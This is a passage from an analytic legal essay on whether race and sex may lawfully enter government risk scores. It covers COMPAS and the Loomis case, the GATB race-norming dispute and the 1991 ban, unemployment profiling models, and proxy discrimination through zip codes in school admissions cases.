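*Manhart* therefore goes further than *Craig*. Brennan found the correlation between sex and drunk driving too weak, which implies that a stronger one might pass. Stevens assumed a strong correlation and held that it made no difference. If a city police department scored applicants on how likely they were to quit within two years, a weight for sex would violate Title VII however well sex predicted quitting. Since 1991, Congress has also barred employers from adjusting test scores or cut-offs by sex. But Title VII covers employment, so it does not bind a parole board scoring prisoners.

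### Sex in a sentencing score

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending on scales from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge cited the scores among his reasons for refusing probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

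Loomis argued that the judge, by relying on COMPAS, had unlawfully sentenced him on the basis of his sex. Neither side could say exactly how the tool used sex, because its maker, Northpointe, treats the formula as a trade secret. Loomis believed that being male raised a person's score, while the state believed that COMPAS scored everyone the same way and then ranked each person against others of the same sex.

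In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote that a tool would misclassify both men and women if it did not distinguish between them. She reasoned that using sex made the scores more accurate, and that this served defendants as well as the courts and was not a discriminatory purpose. She added that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his sex, since the judge had also cited the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's criminal history.

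Loomis quoted *Craig* in his argument, but Bradley pointed out that he had brought his challenge under the Due Process Clause, not the Equal Protection Clause. This mattered because it put the burden on Loomis, and neither he nor the state could see the formula. Under Wisconsin's due process rule, he had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had relied on his sex, whereas *Craig* would have required the state to justify using sex.

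The accuracy argument also depends on whose account of the formula was correct. Suppose a man and a woman have the same raw total, higher than 65% of men's totals and 85% of women's. If COMPAS ranks each sex separately, the man scores seven and the woman scores nine, although she is probably less likely to reoffend. Separate rankings show how a person compares with others of the same sex, but they make comparisons between men and women less accurate. They would also have lowered Loomis's score. Bradley did not settle which account was correct, but her reasoning fits only Loomis's.

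Bradley's use of precedent is also open to question. She relied on an earlier case, *State v. Harris*, in which a judge had criticized an unemployed father whose child's mother worked. The Wisconsin court upheld that sentence because Harris was not looking after his daughter, which gave the judge's remarks a factual basis. Bradley wrote that COMPAS likewise had a factual basis for using sex. But the judge's remarks were based on facts about Harris himself, whereas COMPAS uses facts about men in general. The decision in *Manhart* depended on that distinction, although under a different law.

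Bradley did restrict how judges use the scores. A Wisconsin judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report that contains a score must give the judge five warnings, none of which mentions sex: that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that some studies suggest they rate minority offenders too high, that no one had yet tested the tool on a Wisconsin population, and that its makers did not design it for sentencing.

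Sex can still affect sentences under the restrictions. A judge may use a low score to divert someone who would otherwise go to prison, which is hard to distinguish from using it to decide whether to imprison them. If being female lowers the score, women will get that chance more often than men with the same record.

The law professor Sonja Starr had criticized this practice two years earlier in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014). Bradley cited the article for the fact that men reoffend more, but Starr concluded that sentencing people on such averages violates the Equal Protection Clause. She reads the Supreme Court's sex cases as rejecting statistical generalizations about men and women even when they are true. Starr also argued that the tools predict individual behavior very imprecisely, that no good evidence showed they predicted better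 than judges, and that tools without demographic inputs would probably do about as well. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the Wisconsin court had failed to protect defendants' due process rights.

Starr's constitutional argument is stronger than Bradley's opinion suggests, because Bradley never had to answer it. The claim that leaving sex out reduces accuracy only slightly is weaker. It may be true for the tool as a whole, since most people in the criminal justice system are men, but it is not true for women.

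### What leaving sex out does to women

In the invented parole example, suppose that 85 of every 100 past prisoners with the record in question were men, and that the true rate is 41% for men and 30% for women. A model without sex gives everyone with that record the weighted average, about 40%. This barely changes the men's scores but overstates the women's risk by about ten points, because most of the prisoners in the data were men.

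*Gender, Risk Assessment, and Sanctioning* (2016), by Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp, looked for this pattern in the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people. The tool leaves out sex. Among 14,310 federal offenders, it predicted arrest well for both sexes. On average, women scored about a third of a standard deviation lower than men, entirely because men had longer criminal records. Even so, women were arrested less often than men with the same score, so the probability attached to a given score was too high for them.

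Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel report in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, fewer than half of the women who scored seven on COMPAS, another risk tool, reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five. A formula that ignored sex would produce a gap like this, and so would one that ranked women only against other women.

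Both studies rely on official records, so Brennan's suspicion about arrests applies to them too. If police overlook some offenses by women, the true gap is smaller than the measured one. Police would have to be very lenient toward women for this to explain a two-point difference on a ten-point scale, but an agency could check by looking separately at serious violent crimes, where officers have less discretion over whom to arrest.

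### Would separate models survive in court?

An agency can correct the error by giving sex a weight, by fitting separate models for men and women (as the federal prison system does in its PATTERN tool), or by keeping one scale and setting a higher cut-off for women. Separate models are the most flexible, because a prior arrest or a drug problem may predict different things for men and for women, but the agency has much less data for the women's model. The choice makes little difference under the Constitution, since in each case the agency treats two people with the same record differently because of their sex.

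Under *Craig*, the agency would have a respectable defense. Preventing crime is at least as important as preventing drunk driving, and the evidence on overstated risk closely links the use of sex to the tool's purpose. As with race, the agency should gather that evidence before it adopts the model, and the evidence should show that the gap remains after the model accounts for everything else the agency could reasonably record. If a fuller criminal history removed most of the difference, the agency would be using sex in place of data it could have collected.

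The principle in *Manhart* would rule out the same model. The man's 41% score is higher because of what other men have done, just as the women in Los Angeles paid more into their pensions because other women lived long. A defender of the model can reply that a pooled model also raises a woman's score because of what men have done. That is true, but Stevens would presumably answer that this is only another subsidy, like the one between the flabby and the fit in group insurance, which is easier to accept for pension contributions than for months in prison.

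Courts have not adopted the *Manhart* principle outside employment, and *B. P. J.* weighs against doing so because it lets states rely on a generalization that does not fit everyone. A well-documented sex adjustment in a recidivism tool would probably survive a court challenge, though this is less certain if officials used it to lengthen sentences than if they used it to decide how closely to supervise someone. State law may be stricter. New Jersey forbids pretrial release recommendations that are "discriminatory based on" gender, though a defendant there could argue that a tool without the adjustment discriminates by overstating women's risk.

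The law still gives agencies a reason to leave sex out of their models. A man who objects to a model's use of sex can make the state justify it, while a woman who objects to its omission has to prove that the agency meant to harm women. That is hard to prove, because agencies usually leave sex out to look fair.

The man might not gain even if he won. If a court struck the sex weight from the invented tool, everyone with that record would score 40%. He would still be above the 35% cut-off, and the woman, whose real chance of rearrest is 30%, would now be above it too. The Supreme Court has accepted results like this before. In *Craig* it said Oklahoma could set any drinking age that was the same for both sexes. Morales-Santana persuaded the Court that the citizenship rule was unconstitutional, but the justices applied the longer residence requirement to mothers as well, so he did not become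 a citizen.

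## What federal statutes forbid in a score

An agency can justify using race or sex in a model under the Constitution by showing a good enough reason. Title VII does not allow that defense, so accurate life tables did not help the Los Angeles water department in the pension case. Other statutes restrict how agencies use protected characteristics in benefits, loans, housing and job training.

### Five statutes against intentional discrimination

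| Statute | Public bodies it covers | Traits | Forbidden conduct | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title VI | State and local programs with federal funds | Race, color, national origin | Excluding people from a program or denying them its benefits | The funding agency, the Justice Department, people whom the program harms |
| Title VII | Public employers and job-referral offices | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin | Discrimination in hiring, pay, promotion and referral | The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Justice Department, workers and applicants |
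| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Federal, state and local lenders | Race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance | Discrimination in any part of a credit transaction | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and other regulators, applicants |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing authorities and public mortgage lenders | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability, having children | Discrimination in sales, rentals and home loans | The Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Justice Department, tenants and applicants |
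| Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, section 188 | Federally funded job training and job centers | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age, disability, political affiliation or belief, citizenship (for people authorized to work) | Excluding people from a program or denying them its benefits | The Labor Department's Civil Rights Center, the Justice Department |

Title VI adds little to the Constitution's rule on race, because the Supreme Court reads both to forbid the same intentional discrimination. A funding recipient can therefore still argue that its race predictor meets strict scrutiny. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in the Harvard case that the words of Title VI rule out that argument, but only Justice Clarence Thomas joined him. Title VI does add penalties. A federal department can withdraw its grants, and people harmed by a score can sue a state agency for damages, which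 the Constitution alone usually does not let them do.

Title VII is stricter. *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* includes governments and their agencies among the "persons" who can be employers. Under the version in the U.S. Code, an applicant only has to show that race was "a motivating factor" in a decision, so even a small weight on race in a long formula is enough. The employer cannot plead business necessity, because the statute allows that defense only for disparate impact. Employers may hire by sex, religion or national origin where the job truly requires it, but not by race. An employer that would have made the same choice anyway still breaks the law, although it owes no damages.

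The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets a lender use age in a statistically sound credit score, provided that the score does not count an older applicant's age against them. The act makes no similar allowance for race or sex. Unlike Title VI, it also covers federal lenders. Black farmers relied on the act when they sued the Department of Agriculture over farm loans in the 1990s, and they won a settlement in 1999.

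Under the Fair Housing Act, a housing authority could not use race to score applicants for apartments, even to keep its buildings integrated. Starrett City, a subsidized housing complex in Brooklyn, reserved apartments for each racial group for the same purpose, and Black applicants waited much longer than white ones. A federal appeals court ruled against the complex in 1988.

Section 188 matters most for unemployment scores, because state unemployment offices are partners in the local job centers that the act funds. The section gives claimants no express right to sue, so someone who objects to a score normally complains to the state or to the Civil Rights Center.

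### Ranking job seekers within their own race

The Labor Department once ran a scoring system that, according to its critics, violated the principle behind all five statutes. The department's U.S. Employment Service helps state job offices match unemployed people with employers. In 1947 it began offering those offices the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of tests of reasoning, perception and dexterity.

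By 1980 the service's research suggested that the test predicted performance in nearly every job, and the service wanted states to use it far more. But Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. Employers who hired the top scorers would have hired few applicants from either group, and might have faced disparate-impact lawsuits. Linda Gottfredson, a psychologist and one of the leading critics of race-norming, argues in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994) that the service adjusted the scores because it feared that employers would otherwise avoid the test.

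The service compared each applicant only with people in the same group, using the categories Black, Hispanic and "other." Suppose that 70 percent of Black workers in its past results scored below 283, and 70 percent of white workers scored below 327. A Black applicant with 283 and a white applicant with 327 would both receive a percentile score of 70, and the office would treat them as equals. A white applicant with 320 would receive less than 70 and rank behind the Black applicant with 283.

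The scores of 283 and 327 are the actual figures for one family of jobs. Gottfredson reports that for many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 became a percentile of 79 for a Black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else. If an office referred the top 30% of its list to employers, it referred roughly 30% of each group. Employers saw the percentile but not the applicant's group, so they could easily assume that two people with a 70 had done equally well on the test.

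In 1986 William Bradford Reynolds, who headed the Justice Department's civil rights division, objected that this was intentional discrimination. Title VII made it unlawful for an employment agency to "classify or refer" people by race. The Labor Department could cite a 1979 Supreme Court decision that allowed some voluntary programs to bring Black workers into jobs that had long excluded them. The National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law* notes that the Justice Department's view of the law changed sharply in 1981, when a new administration took office, but sees the dispute mainly as a sign of the country's divisions over preferential treatment.

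The two departments agreed that the Employment Service would stop expanding the system until the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government on technical questions, had reviewed it.

### The 1989 review

The academy's committee found that the test was useful but weak. The correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings averaged about 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. If anything, the test slightly overrated Black applicants rather than underrating them, since Black workers received somewhat lower job ratings than white workers with the same score.

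Even so, the committee thought unadjusted scores would be unfair. *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of the National Academies' review, explains why with data on 136 carpenters who took the test and whose supervisors rated their work.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Poor workers who passed the test | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
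| People who failed the test but were good workers | 11 of 22 (50%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |
| People who passed the test but were poor workers | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

In the top half of the table, the test looks unfair to Black carpenters because half of the good ones failed it. In the bottom half, it looks unfair to white carpenters because a white carpenter who failed was twice as likely to be good at the job as a Black carpenter who failed. The groups are small, and the ratings depend on the supervisors' fairness, but the conflict is not a quirk of the sample, because a test can satisfy both standards only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have the same pattern of scores and performance.

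Two numbers determine how large the conflict is. Let m be the gap between the groups' average test scores and r the correlation between scores and performance, with both scales in standard deviations. If a score predicts the same performance in both groups, the gap in average performance is r × m. That performance gap accounts for only r × r × m of the gap in test scores. Among workers who perform equally well, the remaining gap in test scores is therefore

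m − r²m = m(1 − r²)

With m = 1 and r = 0.3, the result is 0.91, so on average a Black worker scores almost a full standard deviation below a white worker who does the job equally well. The gap is larger when the test is weaker, which is why the committee thought the case for adjustment depended on how badly the test predicted.

The National Academies' *Central Recommendations* advised the government to keep adjusting scores so that able applicants of each group would have about the same chance of referral. Another method would have closed 91% of the gap between groups, but the committee slightly preferred the existing one, which was simpler and closed all of it. It also wanted employers to see both an applicant's percentile within their own group and their chance of being a better-than-average worker. At the 84th percentile, that chance would be 50% for a Black applicant and 60% for a white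 applicant. A white applicant at the 16th percentile would still have a 40% chance, so employers could see how weakly the test predicted performance.

Before the committee finished its review, Richard Seymour of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law urged it to oppose any further use of the test for referrals, because he thought the test underrated Black workers. The committee answered in the review that he had mistaken unequal errors for biased predictions. Gottfredson later objected that when group averages differ, every imperfect test fails the committee's standard unless it is biased in favor of the lower-scoring group. The formula supports this, because the gap among equally good workers disappears only if m is 0 or r is 1.

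Gottfredson also pointed out that the test's errors hurt low scorers of every race, while the adjustment helped only Black and Hispanic applicants, starting with the highest scorers among them. The committee had itself said that the errors were tied to low scores, not race. The point about high scorers is a weaker objection, since the highest scorers among the people an unadjusted test rejects are the most likely to do the job well.

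The committee claimed too much when it called its adjustment "scientifically justified." Statistics can show who bears the errors under each rule, but not whether the government should use race to move those errors from one group to another, a question Congress decided two years later.

### The 1991 ban

In July 1990 Labor Secretary Elizabeth Dole proposed to suspend the test for two years of study. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), an opinion article, criticized Dole for discarding a valid test to get rid of a bad scoring rule. According to Gottfredson, the committee's definition of fairness had entered the legislative history of a civil rights bill that President George H. W. Bush vetoed in 1990. When the bill's sponsors tried again in 1991, they were already denying that they wanted hiring quotas, and they accepted a ban on score adjustment.

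42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l) makes it unlawful, when selecting or referring people for jobs or promotions, to "adjust the scores of" an employment test, "use different cutoff scores," or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Labor Department then told state offices to stop adjusting scores, as JTA's *ADL Hails Ban on Race Norming* reported, but it kept the test those offices used. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*, about 30 state agencies were giving it to some 600,000 applicants a year. The department sent the 1991 policy to apprenticeship staff again in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Bulletin 99-20* (1999) because it had learned that few people had received it.

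The ban most clearly covers scores that an employer changes after the test. If a city scores job applicants on how likely they are to quit, it cannot add points for race, convert the results into percentiles within each group or set a lower cut-off for women. Separate models for men and women would almost certainly be unlawful too, because a man and a woman who gave the same answers would get different scores.

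Courts have been more tolerant of different standards for men and women in physical tests. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14, and a man who did 29 sued under Title VII. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court held that an employer may set different fitness standards if they reflect physiological differences and are equally hard for both sexes to meet. This reasoning is of little use to designers of risk models, who would have to show that a sex difference in an outcome such as quitting is physiological.

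### The rules for unemployment models

Two years after the ban, Congress required states to identify unemployed people likely to exhaust their benefits. The Labor Department's 1994 letter barred ten traits from these predictions, including race, sex and age. These traits closely match those in section 188 and in the job-training law then in force, which helps explain why the letter covers so many more traits than Title VI.

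The letter leaves states some discretion. A model must use either industry or occupation, while education, years in the last job and the unemployment rate are optional. In one example in the letter, a state with 25 places in a job-search program may fill 15 from its ranking and the other 10 by any method it thinks appropriate. The letter's ban covers only the profiling system, but Title VI and section 188 would still stop a state from choosing those ten people by race.

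When claimants tie for the last places, the state must choose among them at random. The U.S. Department of Labor wrote that this would treat claimants fairly and make the system legally defensible. Bock-Dill (1995), in *Worker Profiling and Due Process*, worried that any shortage of places would lead similar claimants who were treated differently to sue. That risk seems small for a ranking by industry or education, which needs only a rational basis.

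Most states started from a national model with five predictors: education, years in the last job, industry, occupation and the unemployment rate. Maryland tested it first and adapted it, according to a later U.S. Department of Labor paper on state models. Maryland's version sorted education into five levels and occupation into nine categories, and used job growth in the claimant's industry and local unemployment. *Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services Evaluation of State Worker Profiling Models* (Sullivan, Coffey and colleagues, 2007), a review for the Labor Department, found that 38 states and territories used logistic regression by 2006.

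### How accurate are the models?

Sullivan and colleagues compared each state's model with choosing claimants at random. In Arkansas, 26,273 claimants, or 49.9%, exhausted their benefits. Of the 26,273 claimants with the highest scores, 54.6% exhausted their benefits. That is about 1,250 more people who exhausted their benefits than a random draw of the same size would have included.

They put this on a scale from 0, for a model no better than chance, to 1, for perfect prediction:

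1 − (100 − 54.64) / (100 − 49.9) = 0.095

Among the 28 states with usable data, New York did best at 0.25 and Iowa worst at 0.01. Half the states scored below about 0.09. Many models were old, since 17 states had never updated theirs with new data.

Better use of permitted facts improved the models in some states. Sullivan and colleagues rebuilt the models of nine states and raised Arkansas from 0.095 to 0.154 and West Virginia from 0.164 to 0.243, but Texas barely changed. They apparently tested the new weights on the same claims used to set them, which would inflate the results.

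One of the best predictors was the share of a claimant's former wages that the benefit replaced, which only 15 states used. For Arizona, the reviewers fitted a model with this predictor alone:

z = 0.876 × (share replaced) − 0.998

A claimant whose benefit replaced 62% of former wages had a z of −0.459, or a 39% chance of exhausting benefits. The same person's chance was 14% under Arizona's own model and 48% under the reviewers' fuller models. A claimant's place in line can thus depend heavily on which lawful predictors a state chooses.

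The review did not estimate how much accuracy states lose by leaving out race, sex and age, which economists have since tested on unemployment claims. Its figures are also old. For example, the Washington Employment Security Department has updated its model every other year since 2014. But the U.S. Department of Labor's *Profiling Seminar Reference Materials* (2004), a web page last updated in February 2026, still lists the 2007 review as a resource.

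### State bans on preferences

Some states have gone further than federal law. In 1996 California voters approved Proposition 209, which amended the state constitution to ban discrimination and "preferential treatment" by race, sex, color, ethnicity or national origin. Michigan, Nebraska, Arizona and Oklahoma later added similar bans to their constitutions, and the Supreme Court upheld Michigan's in 2014. Proposition 209 has no exception for a compelling interest, so a public employer in California could not defend a race adjustment even if the adjustment met strict scrutiny. It does allow sex-based qualifications that a job reasonably requires and steps the state must take to keep federal funds.

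California's Proposition 209 applies only to public employment, education and contracting. It would stop a city from adding points for women to a hiring score, or a state university from adding points for Black applicants. It does not cover parole or unemployment benefits, so the state's rules can list sex as an input to a recidivism tool without violating it.

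## When a neutral variable counts as a stand-in for race or sex

A race-blind model usually keeps predictors that correlate with race. In the invented unemployment model, about 0.10 of county's 0.30 weight is a proxy effect. A claimant who proved this in court would probably still lose, because judges ask why the state chose county, not how closely it tracks race. If the state chose it because jobs are scarcer in some counties, courts apply only rational basis review. If officials chose it to move Black claimants up or down the list, and it did so, courts apply strict scrutiny, just as they would if race were in the formula.

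A challenger can win by showing that a variable has no plausible meaning except race, or that officials picked an ordinary variable for a racial reason.

### Variables that can only mean race

In 1910 Oklahoma began to require voters to pass a literacy test, but excused anyone who had been entitled to vote on January 1, 1866, and their descendants. The exemption did not mention race, but hardly any Black people could vote in 1866, four years before the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote because of race. In *Guinn v. United States* (1915), the Supreme Court struck down the exemption because the justices could find no reason other than race for choosing that date.

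Alabama did something similar in 1957 when it redrew the boundary of Tuskegee, turning a square into a figure with 28 sides. According to the Black residents who sued, the new line removed all but four or five of the town's 400 Black voters and not one white voter. The state offered no other explanation for the change, and in *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960), Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the residents' claims, if proved, would come close to a mathematical demonstration that the legislature cared only about separating voters by race.

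Hawaii once let only descendants of the people who lived in the islands in 1778, the year Captain Cook arrived, vote for the trustees of an agency serving Native Hawaiians. The state argued that the rule depended on a date, not on race. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the Court, "Ancestry can be a proxy for race. It is that proxy here."

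These were voting cases, but the same idea applies under the Equal Protection Clause. *Beyond Intent*, an unsigned 2021 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that the Supreme Court presumes a rule invalid if it is an "obvious pretext" for a racial classification, whatever motive officials give. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, quotes an example from a 1993 case: "A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews."

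The Supreme Court has said that a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews. Few predictors in a risk model are such clear stand-ins for a group. A parole score that gave points for belonging to a historically Black fraternity would use one, but county, criminal record and work history all have ordinary uses. A variable with an ordinary use can survive a legal challenge even when it correlates almost perfectly with race or sex.

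In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court declined to treat veteran status as a stand-in for sex, even though more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Massachusetts ranked applicants for state jobs by exam score but placed every veteran who passed above every non-veteran. In 1971 Helen Feeney got the second-highest mark on an exam for a job with the state's dental board but ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. The Court upheld the preference, reasoning that it also disadvantaged the many men who were not veterans.

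A condition that only women have can still count as neutral. In *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974), the Court let California exclude normal pregnancy from its disability insurance, reasoning that people who are not pregnant include both women and men. Congress later overrode that reasoning for employers, but not for a state's benefit programs.

### Ordinary variables chosen for a racial reason

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington, D.C., police failed a verbal test about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court upheld the test because nobody had shown that the city adopted it for a racial purpose.

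Officials seldom announce a racial purpose, so a year later the Court explained how to look for one. A developer wanted to build 190 low- and moderate-income homes in Arlington Heights, a Chicago suburb where 27 of about 64,000 residents were Black, and the village refused to change its zoning. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Court told judges to start with a decision's effect on each race and then consider its history, the events leading up to it, departures from the usual procedure or criteria, and what officials said at the time. The case would have been very different if the village had suddenly rezoned the land on learning of plans for integrated housing. But the land had carried the same zoning since 1959, and the developer lost.

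Feeney's case settled what kind of purpose counts as discriminatory. Massachusetts legislators surely knew that a preference for veterans would favor men, but the Court held that a legislature discriminates only if it acts "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. The Court applied the same rule in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), where a Black prisoner used a large statistical study to show that race affected who received death sentences in Georgia. *Beyond Intent* recounts that the justices accepted the study as valid and still rejected the claim. The prisoner needed evidence that Georgia had passed or kept its death penalty law because of its racial effect.

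Even if a challenger proves that race was one of the reasons an agency chose a variable, the government can still argue that it would have made the same choice without considering race. This defense is unusually easy to test for a risk model, because an analyst can repeat the variable selection using accuracy as the only criterion and check whether the disputed variable is still selected.

### Zip code, criminal history and employment

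A state that uses zip code to predict long unemployment has an obvious innocent reason, so a challenger would need documents. The most damaging would show that officials asked for zip code just after a lawyer told them to remove race, or that they looked at a map of residents by race before grouping the zip codes. The agency's rejection of other variables might be weaker evidence. If the local unemployment rate predicts just as well and the agency rejected it without giving a reason, a judge might wonder why it chose zip code. Fagan asks how a decision-maker can "credibly use it in innocence" if a variable correlates strongly with race and does little for any lawful goal. Correlation matters in that argument only as evidence of motive.

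Alabama once used criminal history for a forbidden purpose. Its 1901 constitutional convention took the vote away from people convicted of certain crimes, including any "involving moral turpitude." The convention's president told delegates their task was to establish white supremacy by law, and they selected offenses they believed Black people committed more often. Within about two years the clause had disqualified roughly ten times as many Black people as white. In *Hunter v. Underwood* (1985), the Supreme Court struck it down without dissent, although one of the two people who sued was white and both had lost the vote for writing bad checks.

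A recidivism tool is different because past crimes do predict future arrests, and a parole board can show that they do. Evidence that the board used criminal history as a stand-in for race would therefore have to come from how the tool counts convictions. Suppose a board counted convictions for drug possession but not for drunk driving, knew which racial group each choice affected, and had test results showing that the choice did not improve the predictions. That would somewhat resemble Alabama's list. A board that counted every conviction and weighted each by how well it predicted rearrest would face little legal risk, even if heavier policing had inflated the records of Black defendants.

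Employment is harder to classify, because the same rule can be adopted for convenience or for racial reasons. The Social Security Act of 1935, which created the unemployment insurance system, left out farm and domestic workers, and with them about two-thirds of Black workers. Many historians have seen this as a concession to win Southern votes in Congress. Larry DeWitt, a historian at the Social Security Administration, argued in 2010 that Treasury officials had asked for the exclusion because they doubted they could collect payroll taxes from so many households and farms. Both motives could have played a part, and the records had not settled the question by then.

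"Years in the last job," a predictor in many state unemployment models, raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because it will on average be lower for women who have left work to raise children. Under *Feeney*, that is not a violation if the state uses the variable because it helps the model predict. If a state stopped counting part-time years, a woman who sued would want to know who proposed the change, whether it improved the model, and whether anyone had discussed which workers it would affect.

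### Whose intent is in a fitted model?

*Beyond Intent* argues that looking for a discriminatory purpose doesn't work when a formula makes the predictions. An algorithm has no motives, and the judge who reads a defendant's score did not choose its inputs. The designers chose the data, the outcome to predict and often the variables, but if they used complex machine learning, they may be unable to explain how the tool weighs the variables. If asked about their motives, they can say they wanted accurate predictions. In criminal justice, unequal policing means that the most accurate predictors tend to correlate with race.

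The note's example is the Wisconsin COMPAS case, where the court accepted accuracy as a reason for using sex and did not look further into the designers' choices.

The first part of this argument seems overstated for most public tools. As the note observes, the tools that courts commonly use in sentencing resemble automated checklists. People proposed each item, and there are probably minutes or emails about it. The problem is more serious when software picks twenty predictors from several hundred columns, because then nobody has decided to use zip code. But someone still put zip code among the columns, and someone approved the finished model. Under *Feeney*, reaffirming a policy counts as well as adopting it, so an agency cannot entirely avoid the question of intent by leaving the choice to a program.

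The larger obstacle for challengers is that even a thorough search for discriminatory intent will usually find only that officials wanted accuracy. An official who learns that a model scores Black defendants higher and keeps it because it predicts well has acted in spite of the racial effect rather than because of it. *Beyond Intent* mentions one judge, Guido Calabresi, who argued that it could be unconstitutional for a legislature to enact a sentencing rule knowing of its heavy racial impact, but that is not the rule in *Feeney* or *McCleskey*.

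The note therefore proposes replacing the search for intent with a test based mainly on effects. A defendant would use statistics to show that a tool has an unequal racial effect, and then show that the outcome it predicts is open to racial bias. The state would then have to justify the tool with some reason other than accuracy, since accurately predicting a biased measure has little value. A challenge to COMPAS, which predicts arrests, could force the state to give such a reason, but a challenge to a model that predicts whether people will exhaust their benefits probably could not.

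The Supreme Court has allowed similar shortcuts elsewhere. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a Texas jury selection case, it inferred discrimination from a group's underrepresentation and a selection process that was easy to abuse. *Beyond Intent* argues that *McCleskey* need not prevent a similar inference for risk tools, because the Georgia study covered the choices of many prosecutors and juries, while a risk tool applies one formula to everybody. That distinction is fair, but *McCleskey* also rested on the discretion that sentencing requires, and judges who treat a score as advice still exercise that discretion. The note described a pure effects test as unlikely to be adopted soon, and the Court has since moved further toward an intent test in *Callais*.

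### Zip codes in school admissions

The best-documented recent disputes over geography are about selective public schools, and there the officials were trying to admit more Black and Hispanic students.

During the pandemic, Boston dropped the entrance exam for its three selective schools. For the 2021 intake, it gave 20% of the seats to the students with the best grades in the city. It divided the rest among zip codes according to how many school-age children lived in each, so students competed within their zip code, and it filled the seats of the poorest zip codes first. The white share of seats fell from 40% to 31% and the Asian share from 21% to 18%. A group of parents sued.

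Around the same time, the school board of Fairfax County, Virginia, changed admissions at Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology (TJ). It dropped the standardized tests and reserved places for the top 1.5% of eighth graders at each public middle school. It also gave credit to students who came from poor families, were learning English or attended schools that had sent few students to TJ. Application readers did not know the applicants' race or names. In one year the Asian American share of offers fell from 73% to 54%.

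Federal appeals courts upheld both plans in 2023. In the TJ case, a divided court compared offers with applications and found that Asian American students still did better than average, with about 49% of applications and 54% of offers. In the Boston case, the judges noted that white and Asian students still won a larger share of seats than their share of the city's school-age children. Neither court thought the plan had a discriminatory effect, so even strong evidence of a discriminatory purpose would not have been enough to strike it down.

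The Supreme Court declined to hear the TJ case in February 2024 and the Boston case that December. Justice Samuel Alito dissented both times, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas. He described the TJ ruling as holding that intentional discrimination is constitutional "so long as it is not too severe." In the Boston case he called the reasoning a "glaring constitutional error" and pointed to text messages between school committee members, one of whom was "sick of westie whites," meaning white residents of the West Roxbury neighborhood. Justice Neil Gorsuch shared some of Alito's concerns but noted that Boston had already replaced the plan.

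Alito is right that a group can suffer discrimination while still doing well. If a city took ten places from Asian students because they were Asian, that would be discrimination however many they had left. But his approach treats the old system as the neutral starting point. There is no more reason to call the old TJ test neutral than the new grade rule, and almost any change in criteria will change some group's share of places. An agency that replaces a risk model has the same problem, because the new model is bound to raise some groups' scores and lower others'.

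A third appeals court has since come closer to Alito's view. In 2021 Philadelphia automatically admitted every qualified applicant from six zip codes to its four most competitive high schools and entered other qualified applicants in a lottery. Most residents were Black or Hispanic in five of those zip codes, and white residents were the largest group in the sixth. Three parents sued, and in 2024 a district judge ruled against them without a trial. In *Sargent v. School District of Philadelphia* (2026), Judge Thomas Hardiman wrote for a unanimous panel that the parents had enough evidence to go to trial.

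The evidence was of the kinds listed in *Arlington Heights*. The school board had set a goal of raising the Black and Hispanic share of qualified students at selective schools from 33.8% to at least 52%, to bring it closer to their share of the population. The district announced the rules the day before applications opened. Its head of equity testified that race was "always a consideration" in discussions of changing the criteria.

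The research chief whose office picked the six zip codes swore, however, that her staff had not considered race, only which ones sent the fewest students to the four schools. Hardiman did not need to reject her account, because it explained how the office chose those six, while other officials' testimony explained why the district wanted a zip code preference at all. An agency could face the same problem with a risk model if an analyst honestly chose variables for their accuracy but the board wanted the model for a racial reason.

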